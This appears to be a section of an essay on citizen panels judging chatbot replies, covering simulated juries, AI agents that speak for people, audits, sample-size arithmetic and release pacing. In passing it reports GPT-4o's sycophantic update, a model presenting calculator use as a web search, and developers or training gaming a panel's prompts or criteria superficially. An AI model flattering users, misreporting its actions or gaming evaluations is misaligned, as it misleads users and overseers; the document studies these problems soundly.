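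Examples can also make a criterion less vague. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, describe a University of Washington project that collects people's decisions on cases instead of general principles. Experts list the details that might matter, and software writes variations on each case. In one case, a guest won't leave an apartment, and the variations change the guest's sex, the length of the stay and the state. A panel could do the same with its rule that replies about chest pain must begin by telling people to seek emergency care. It would judge replies to a patient, a worried relative, a nursing student and a novelist, and attach its verdicts to the rule.

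### Predicting each member's vote

Software can also imitate people's judgments without written criteria. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trained software on 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. The software used a comment's text and each rater's background and earlier ratings to predict how that rater would score it, much as a streaming service predicts which films a customer will like.

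The user then chooses a jury, for example six men and six women with a certain mix of political views. The software uses the people in the data to form 100 juries that fit this description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages. The software can also report how many of the juries would have decided differently.

Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes the same prediction for everybody. A version given people's backgrounds but not their individual histories was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from the histories. The ordinary classifier was also much less accurate for Black raters than for Asian raters, a gap that nearly disappeared with the full model. For groups of ten real raters, the error in the average was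 0.27 points, compared with 0.41.

Sixteen moderators of online communities chose juries that were more diverse than the people in the data. These juries changed about 14% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that people disagreed about. The choice of jurors can therefore decide the verdict on contested outputs. Gordon and colleagues leave that choice to whoever runs the system. A citizen panel should instead use the members selected by lottery, and the software could then predict every member's vote.

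This would stop the result from depending on which ten members happen to judge an output, though it would still depend on who was on the panel. It would also need a lot of data. The raters in the study gave more than 500,000 ratings, while the 50-person panel in the earlier example could give about 12,000 in eight hours. Each panel member would rate far more items than a typical rater in the study, but the software would probably still have to learn from the ratings of people outside the panel.

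A harder problem is that Gordon and colleagues predict how people would judge an output without discussing it. A simulated jury that only averages votes would accept the chatbot's reply that gives the adult dose for a toddler, because the one member who notices the mistake cannot persuade the others. Organisers could train the software on votes cast after discussion, but 240 outputs, each judged by ten people, would provide only 2,400 votes.

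Giving software a person's opinion in words may not work much better. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), people wrote down their opinion on a public question and then judged summaries of what others had said. AI models given the same opinion and summaries produced ratings that correlated with the person's own at 0.4 or less. A small model trained on 3,600 such judgments reached about 0.48. A few sentences of opinion therefore seem to be a weak basis for casting a vote on someone's behalf, although judging a summary is a different task from judging a chatbot's reply, and a whole panel's verdict may be easier to predict than one person's rating.

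### Agents that speak for people

If averaging votes misses the discussion, software could try to simulate the discussion too. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested AI agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf. Each of the 746 American participants took part in three processes, in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy by itself.

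The task was to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety. Participants did not judge any AI outputs, so the results provide little evidence of how accurate an agent's verdicts would be, but they do show how people feel about an agent that speaks for them.

Participants liked joining the discussion best and the single AI least. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the two, and 82% of the gap in how fair people found them. The 68% figure matches a questionnaire given after each process. The agents closed about 58% of the gap when participants compared the three processes directly, and about 40% in ratings made during the processes. Taking part directly also meant talking to four machines, so the study doesn't show how agents compare with a discussion among citizens.

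Most participants thought that their agent had represented them accurately, but one felt that the agent "was steamrolled", and another complained of having no agency after such a short interview. Participants also changed their minds during the processes, shifting their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. A panel discusses an output partly so that members can change their minds, and if an agent is based only on what a member thought beforehand, any change of mind it simulates is a guess.

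The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented invented people. An agent had more influence on the final budget if it spoke later, or if its instructions told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences in numbers. Influence also depended on the model, with Claude Opus 5 having the most and Mistral Large the least. Members who knew how to instruct an agent would therefore have more say than those who didn't, an imbalance that trained facilitators try to prevent in a real panel. If agents ever discuss outputs for a panel, the organisers should give everyone the same model and message length, and randomise the speaking order.

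Agents may also agree too easily. In another 1,000 discussions, the agents drafted a written policy instead of a budget, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because they already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets so the agents would have something to disagree about. Real members often disagree about contested outputs, so a unanimous verdict from their agents would be suspicious. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say, not to replace people.

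### Whether the citizens still decide

Delegating a panel's judgment isn't unusual. Staff at Australia's advertising regulator close many complaints because its panel has dismissed similar ones before, and any panel that writes a rule expects somebody else to apply it. A rule can remain the citizens' own if they chose the wording, have seen it applied to real outputs and can change it when they dislike the results.

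*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* defined a person's will as their final judgment after deliberation. A simulated vote is software's estimate of that judgment, about an output the person has never seen. The simulated member can also keep voting for years after the real one has left or changed their mind. Written criteria are easier to dispute than a prediction, because anyone can read them. I'd call a simulated verdict a forecast, and a developer that publishes one should do the same.

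Criteria don't guarantee that citizens decide, either. In the collective alignment study, OpenAI chose the prompts and the possible replies. A researcher or an AI model turned people's answers into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and after an internal review the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and that a process with so many automated parts may not seem legitimate enough.

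The company also had reasonable grounds for keeping the final say. Participants looked at one prompt at a time and had no reason to think about wider risks, such as large-scale political manipulation. But a panel could hear evidence about those risks before writing its criteria, so this objection applies more to relying on a survey than to letting citizens decide.

Moats and Ganguly studied an earlier OpenAI programme that gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out forms of public participation. They quote a critic who calls such exercises "market research" unless the results are binding. Some of the teams suspected that OpenAI already had its own plan. These criticisms seem a little harsh for the later study, which led to changes in the Spec, although OpenAI still chose which ones. A developer that won't promise to adopt a panel's criteria could at least promise to publish its reasons for every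 refusal and to let the members vote on the final wording.

Another danger, Gordon and colleagues warn, is that a platform could use a simulated jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. The developer chose to deploy the software and should remain responsible for what it does, no matter whose votes it is meant to predict.

### Auditing the software's verdicts

A panel can check only a tiny share of the software's verdicts, so it can control the software only if its checks have consequences. Before the audit, the organisers and the developer should agree how much the software may disagree with the panel and what happens if it exceeds that limit. For example, they could agree to stop using it for medical advice.

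The members should judge a random sample of all outputs without seeing the software's verdicts, as they would when correcting an automated judge. Some disagreement is inevitable, since two groups of citizens also disagree. The fairest standard for the software is therefore a second group. Suppose a panel with time for 240 verdicts judges 160 outputs, 80 of them in two separate groups. The groups disagree with each other on eight of the 80, or 10%, while the software disagrees with 48 of the 240 verdicts, or 20%. If mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, a group's error rate $e$ and the software's error rate $s$ follow from

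$$2e(1-e)=0.10,\qquad s(1-e)+e(1-s)=0.20$$

This gives an error rate of about 5% for a group and 16% for the software, about three times as high. The estimate is rough because, with only 80 outputs, the true rate of disagreement between groups could be anywhere from about 5% to 19%.

The panel also needs to find out why the software was wrong. Members can first give their own verdict on an output and then say whether it breaks the written rule. Suppose the software rejects a reply to a novelist because it doesn't begin with emergency advice. If the members agree that the reply breaks the chest-pain rule but find it acceptable, the rule is too broad and needs an exception. If they think the rule never applied to fiction, the software has misapplied it. If they reject a reply that breaks no rule, the criteria have a gap. A better model wouldn't fix the broad rule or the gap, because those are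 problems with the criteria.

Each panel member who is simulated can check the votes that the software predicted for them. A member could judge 20 outputs alone, compare the results with the predictions and withdraw from the simulation if the predictions are poor. The audit should report errors for different groups of members as well as the average, as Gordon and colleagues recommend, because software could predict most members' votes well and still get a minority's votes wrong.

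Audits become more important once a developer trains a model to satisfy the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that such training can produce long, checklist-like replies that meet each criterion only superficially. A reply to the worried parent might mention trust, privacy and safety and still give instructions for secretly reading every message. Software that checks the criteria one by one could give that reply full marks, so the panel should judge the whole reply before looking at the list.

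## Keeping up with new model releases

A failure rate measured on one version of an AI system may be out of date by the time the panel reports it. Panels can save time by comparing two versions directly, or by deciding in advance what any version is allowed to do. Some advocates of citizens' assemblies would instead let citizens slow down AI development.

### Release dates and meeting dates

Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November, according to Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis points out in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that this made four models in seven weeks. Google sells them side by side at different prices and speeds, so they aren't four versions of one product. But Neon replaced Argon in the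 Gemini app after seven weeks.

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience was meeting during the period of all four releases. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries deliberated for three months. They finished on 22 November with 23 recommendations on subjects from media literacy to AI. The panel wasn't trying to be quick, and its subject was far broader than one chatbot's replies.

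A smaller panel would also have been too late for Argon. A citizens' jury usually needs at least five weeks' preparation and then meets over five weeks on average. If preparation had started the day Argon came out, the jury would have finished on 9 December, three weeks after Argon left the app. A standing panel needs no recruitment, so it could start on a new release within days.

A single release can also behave differently depending on its settings. Neon has four effort levels, which set how much it reasons before answering. On one benchmark, Artificial Analysis scored it at 33.4% on the "high" level but 28.0% on the next level up. The benchmark measures ability, not acceptability, but replies that differ in quality may also differ in how a panel would judge them. Organisers should therefore record the setting used for each output and sample outputs from each setting in proportion to its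 use.

### Updates without a new name

Developers also change models without renaming them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and all free users had the earlier version back by the next day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Willison (2025), a software developer, notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had by then received five major updates since its launch.

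ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time. At the rate measured a few months later, they would have sent more than 5 billion messages in those three days, though not all to GPT-4o. No citizen panel could have reported in time to prevent this.

Smaller changes are even more common. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several releases of GPT-5 models. The typical rate varied more within a release than between releases, although the largest changes came between releases. Edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, probably caused part of the variation. A panel that compared one week of the old release with one week of the new one could therefore mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new release. Sampling several weeks of each release would help, as would a dated list of changes from the developer.

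### What a panel can reuse

If a panel has decided that a certain reply about chest pain is unacceptable, that verdict still applies after new models are released, whichever model wrote the reply. It holds until the facts or the public's standards change, for example when a helpline recommended in the reply closes. But a new model will hardly ever write the same long reply word for word, so old verdicts rarely settle new cases. They are more useful as practice cases for new panel members and for checking whether a new automated judge agrees with the panel.

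Written criteria also remain usable when new models are released, and they apply to replies nobody has seen yet. OpenAI tries to keep its Model Spec free of details about how it trains its models because, as *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains, those details may change even when the desired behaviour doesn't. But the company has had to add rules for autonomous agents, users under 18, and interactions that go beyond text. Other advice has become unnecessary, such as telling models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, which newer models have learned to do in training. A panel would need to update its criteria in the same way, and missing criteria are more dangerous than redundant ones.

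When organisers compare two releases, they should judge both by the same version of the criteria. OpenAI acknowledges that its chart of progress over time partly reflects scoring old models by recent rules, though it considers the effect small.

An estimated failure rate goes out of date because it depends on the model and on what people ask it, and both change. Still, the old rate is often a reasonable guess. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasting method with simply assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. The method did better for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the 20, and the method did better for eight of those. The old rate is thus least reliable when the new release is much better or worse, which is when a developer most needs an accurate estimate.

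### How many verdicts it takes to notice a change

Suppose the panel judges a separate random sample from each release. To tell a failure rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, the number of verdicts it needs on each release is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of cases where nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the panel an 80% chance of noticing a change of the stated size, which statisticians call 80% power. The table uses the earlier figures for a 50-person panel, which are 120 verdicts a day and £89 to £125 per extra verdict.

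| Change in failure rate | Verdicts per release | Days of judging | Cost per release, without start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5%, or the reverse | 430 | 4 | £38,000–£54,000 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 19 | £205,000–£288,000 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 | 196 | £2.1 million–£2.9 million |

Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn. A panel trying to detect a change from 2% to 1% would need 77 days of judging to cover all four, but seven weeks have only 35 working days.

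A panel giving 240 verdicts per release would miss a fall from 10% to 5% almost half the time. It would reliably detect a change from 10% only if the rate rose to about 19% or more, or fell below 4%.

A gradual decline is harder to detect. If the failure rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each release, detecting the first increase, to 6%, takes about 8,000 verdicts per release. After five such releases the rate has doubled to 10%, but a panel that compared each release only with the previous one would probably have missed the increase. The panel should also compare each new release with a fixed older release.

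### Giving both versions the same prompts

A cheaper method is to give both versions the same prompts. In separate samples, one release may look worse because its sample happened to contain harder requests. With shared prompts, that source of chance disappears. Let $N$ be the number of prompts, $b$ the number on which only the new version fails, and $c$ the number on which only the old one does. The change in the failure rate is then

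$$\frac{b-c}{N}$$

Prompts on which both versions fail, or both succeed, cancel out when the versions are compared. The panel therefore doesn't need to read pairs of replies that are the same in every way that matters.

Suppose a new version cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5% by fixing 6% of replies and spoiling 1%. The panel would need about 217 prompts for the same 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If software finds that 30% of the replies have changed in substance, the panel judges only those 65 pairs, or 130 replies. Separate samples would take 860 verdicts across the two releases. For a fall from 2% to 1%, with 1.2% of replies fixed and 0.2% spoiled, separate samples would take about 4,600 verdicts, and judging only the changed pairs would take 660.

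Those savings hold only if every verdict is right. If groups give the wrong verdict 5% of the time, the first example needs about 330 prompts instead of 217, and nearly 200 verdicts. The members should see the old and new replies shuffled together and unlabelled. Reusing last year's verdicts on the old replies would be cheaper, but if this year's members are stricter, the new version would look worse than it is.

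The software that picks out the changed replies can also make mistakes. New models reword nearly everything, so the software has to compare meaning, and it could miss an important change as small as a dose going from 5 ml to 15 ml. The panel could check 60 of the 152 pairs that the software called unchanged. Even if it found no important differences, up to five of the 152 pairs could still contain one, which is a lot when the two versions truly differ on only 15 prompts.

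Showing the panel only the replies that differ between two versions of a model measures how much the failure rate changed, but not how high it is. If both versions give the adult dose for a toddler, the replies match and the panel never sees the error. The panel therefore still needs to judge an ordinary random sample of replies from time to time.

Williams and colleagues did the first half of this with machines as judges. They cut off recent ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replies predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On a smaller group of these, they could compare the method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. The method was right 12 times out of 13, and the usual tests were right seven times.

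The size of the change was harder to predict. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned a model using web search as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Most of the largest errors arose because the test set-up differed from the real product, so organisers should insist that the developer runs both versions exactly as users would get them.

Agents are harder to compare because an unreleased agent can't safely repeat its tasks on live systems. The researchers had another AI model simulate the results of the agent's actions, using the original records and a copy of the files. An AI model then did no better than chance at telling the simulated records from real ones. A panel could judge such records before the agent is released, though reading a long one would still take hours.

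### How a prompt set goes stale

If the organisers can still run the old version, they can draw new prompts for every comparison. If the developer has retired it, they have to rely on its stored replies, so they can only use the prompts that produced them. Those prompts become less useful over time.

Prompts go out of date as people start asking AI models for different things. For GPT-5.4, using prompts from the previous model's time caused little error compared with the error from the test set-up, so prompts that are a few months old are probably fine. Prompts that are two or three years old work less well. Using WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less only 64% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Organisers could replace a quarter of the prompts at each release and use the other three-quarters to compare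 the results with those from the previous release.

Prompts can also leak into training. If the panel publishes its cases, developers may collect them in the text used to train the next model. A developer could also train on the prompts deliberately, even secret ones, because they reach its computers when somebody sends them to the model. The new version may then improve on the panel's prompts but not on anything else. To check, the panel can judge replies to new prompts on the same subjects. About 200 verdicts on each set are enough to tell a 2% failure rate on the old prompts from 8% on the new ones.

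### Approving each release

A panel could be required to approve each release before it reaches the public. Only this arrangement lets the panel stop a failure it has found from reaching users. With paired prompts and members already trained, the judging in the first example would take little more than a day, or perhaps a week with preparation.

The delay would also apply to improvements, such as a release that fixes dangerous medical advice. A sensible gate would therefore let the developer go back to an approved version immediately, just as OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version. The rules would also have to specify which changes need approval. If only new model names needed it, developers could make important changes without renaming the model, but reviewing every edit to a system prompt would keep the panel working constantly.

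A panel's approval would be weak evidence about rare failures. Even for common ones, a test with 80% power misses one in five releases whose failure rate has risen from 5% to 10%. Panels also have little experience making binding decisions. In the vast majority of the processes that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė studied, members only gave advice, and studies cited by Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė suggest that citizens prefer this. A company that stands to lose money every day until 50 people vote yes also has a strong reason to find out who they are and try to influence them.

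### Auditing after release

In an audit, the panel judges what the released model wrote in response to real requests in real settings, and the developer doesn't have to wait for the panel before release. In the meantime, people who use the model are exposed to any faults the panel has yet to find.

If a release raises the failure rate from 1% to 2%, and the system produces 2.5 billion outputs a day, it causes 25 million extra failures a day. A new panel that took ten weeks to report would do so after 1.75 billion extra failures, and a standing panel that took two weeks would do so after 350 million. If the developer gave the release to only 1% of users for those two weeks, the number would fall to 3.5 million. That seems to me the best option, though those users would be taking a risk for everybody else, and someone should ask them first.

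An audit that is finished too late to stop a release can still be useful. It can show whether the developer broke a promise and whether people harmed by the old version deserve compensation. It can also identify a fault that the next version may have inherited.

### Setting limits in advance

Xiyue argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) that an assembly is well suited to saying what society values and how much risk it will accept. The essay's example is France's citizens' convention on climate, which turned an emissions target into concrete proposals. An assembly is badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials should act within limits that an assembly has set beforehand, and an assembly can later review whether they acted legitimately.

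This suits fast release schedules because the slow work happens before or after the period when a quick response is needed. For example, a panel could decide in spring that if the share of replies encouraging rash decisions doubles for two days, the developer must restore the previous version within 24 hours. An automated judge would track that share, and engineers would restore the earlier version. With such a limit in place, the response to the GPT-4o update would not have depended on OpenAI's judgment alone.

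Panel members have to choose limits for models that don't exist yet. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec for the present or up to three months ahead, and a panel that prepares for 12 weeks needs more than three months to write anything. Limits on effects, such as encouraging rash decisions, will probably last longer than limits on particular features. Members also need to know how much the rates they are limiting vary in ordinary weeks. If they set a limit too low, it would trigger alerts when nothing was wrong, and engineers might learn to ignore them.

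A limit also works only if the developer keeps its promise to respect it. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that, in the 55 cases with data, public authorities carried out more than half of the panel's recommendations 76% of the time and none 11% of the time. This is a good record, but the true rate may be lower, since organisers have more reason to report successes. A company under pressure from competitors may also be less likely than a city council to keep its promises.

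Under Xiyue's division, the members must still know what happened before they can judge whether a company acted legitimately, and the people who diagnosed the incident may work for the company. The reviewing panel would therefore need its own experts and access to the records.

### Letting citizens set the pace

All these arrangements take the speed of releases as given. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose that a citizens' assembly set it instead. Landemore is a political theorist at Yale who designs citizens' assemblies, and Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. They mainly want to avoid losing control of dangerous AI, but a slower pace would also give panels more time to judge chatbot replies.

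Landemore and Tang start from a surprising agreement between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who both said in September 2026 that the industry should pace its development and promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Yet neither company can safely slow down alone, and neither can the United States or China. Landemore and Tang compare this to the stag hunt in game theory, where hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. All the hunters prefer the stag, but they take the hare if they doubt that the others will stay. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do.

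Small doubts about each rival can together be enough to keep a company from slowing down. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to the company, racing ahead is worth 6, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. The company should then slow down only if it is more than 60% sure that all its rivals will. If it has five rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep their word, the chance that all five do is 59%. The company therefore races, even though it would prefer a shared slowdown.

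So the companies need a way to check on each other and a witness they all trust. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators can fill that role if the companies both hire them and define the danger levels. An assembly that represents humanity and is independent of companies and governments might be able to fill it.

I find the diagnosis more convincing than the remedy, but it holds only if everyone prefers the shared slowdown. A government that believes it can win the race and survive has different incentives, and US President Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Hendrix (2026) quotes this in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* and also reports that between 55% and 77% of American adults in five polls said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly might well agree with them, although poll respondents haven't heard the case against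 slowing down, and Americans can't speak for the rest of the world. But Trump's administration has rejected a slowdown despite those polls, and it isn't obvious why it would listen to an assembly.

The assembly would also need time to meet. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore concedes that a worldwide process held in person may be too slow. She proposes three stages. First, a consultation run by AI models could produce a draft within months. People would then improve the draft through online discussions, and local, national and global assemblies could later replace it. The first stage is the weakest because AI models would summarise what people said, and she cites an investigation which found that many models' values were more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. Still, a provisional limit that citizens can replace seems better than no limit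 while they deliberate.

A panel that only judges outputs needs a much smaller slowdown. One release a quarter, with no unannounced changes in between, would leave time for a full set of separate samples, and a standing panel using paired prompts could probably keep up with a release every two weeks. Companies could accept such a limit without slowing their research, since it restricts only what they release. But it would do little about the dangers that worry Landemore and Tang, because companies could keep building stronger models and using them internally. With quarterly releases, users would wait up to three months for improvements, and urgent security fixes would need an exemption, which developers would be tempted to stretch.
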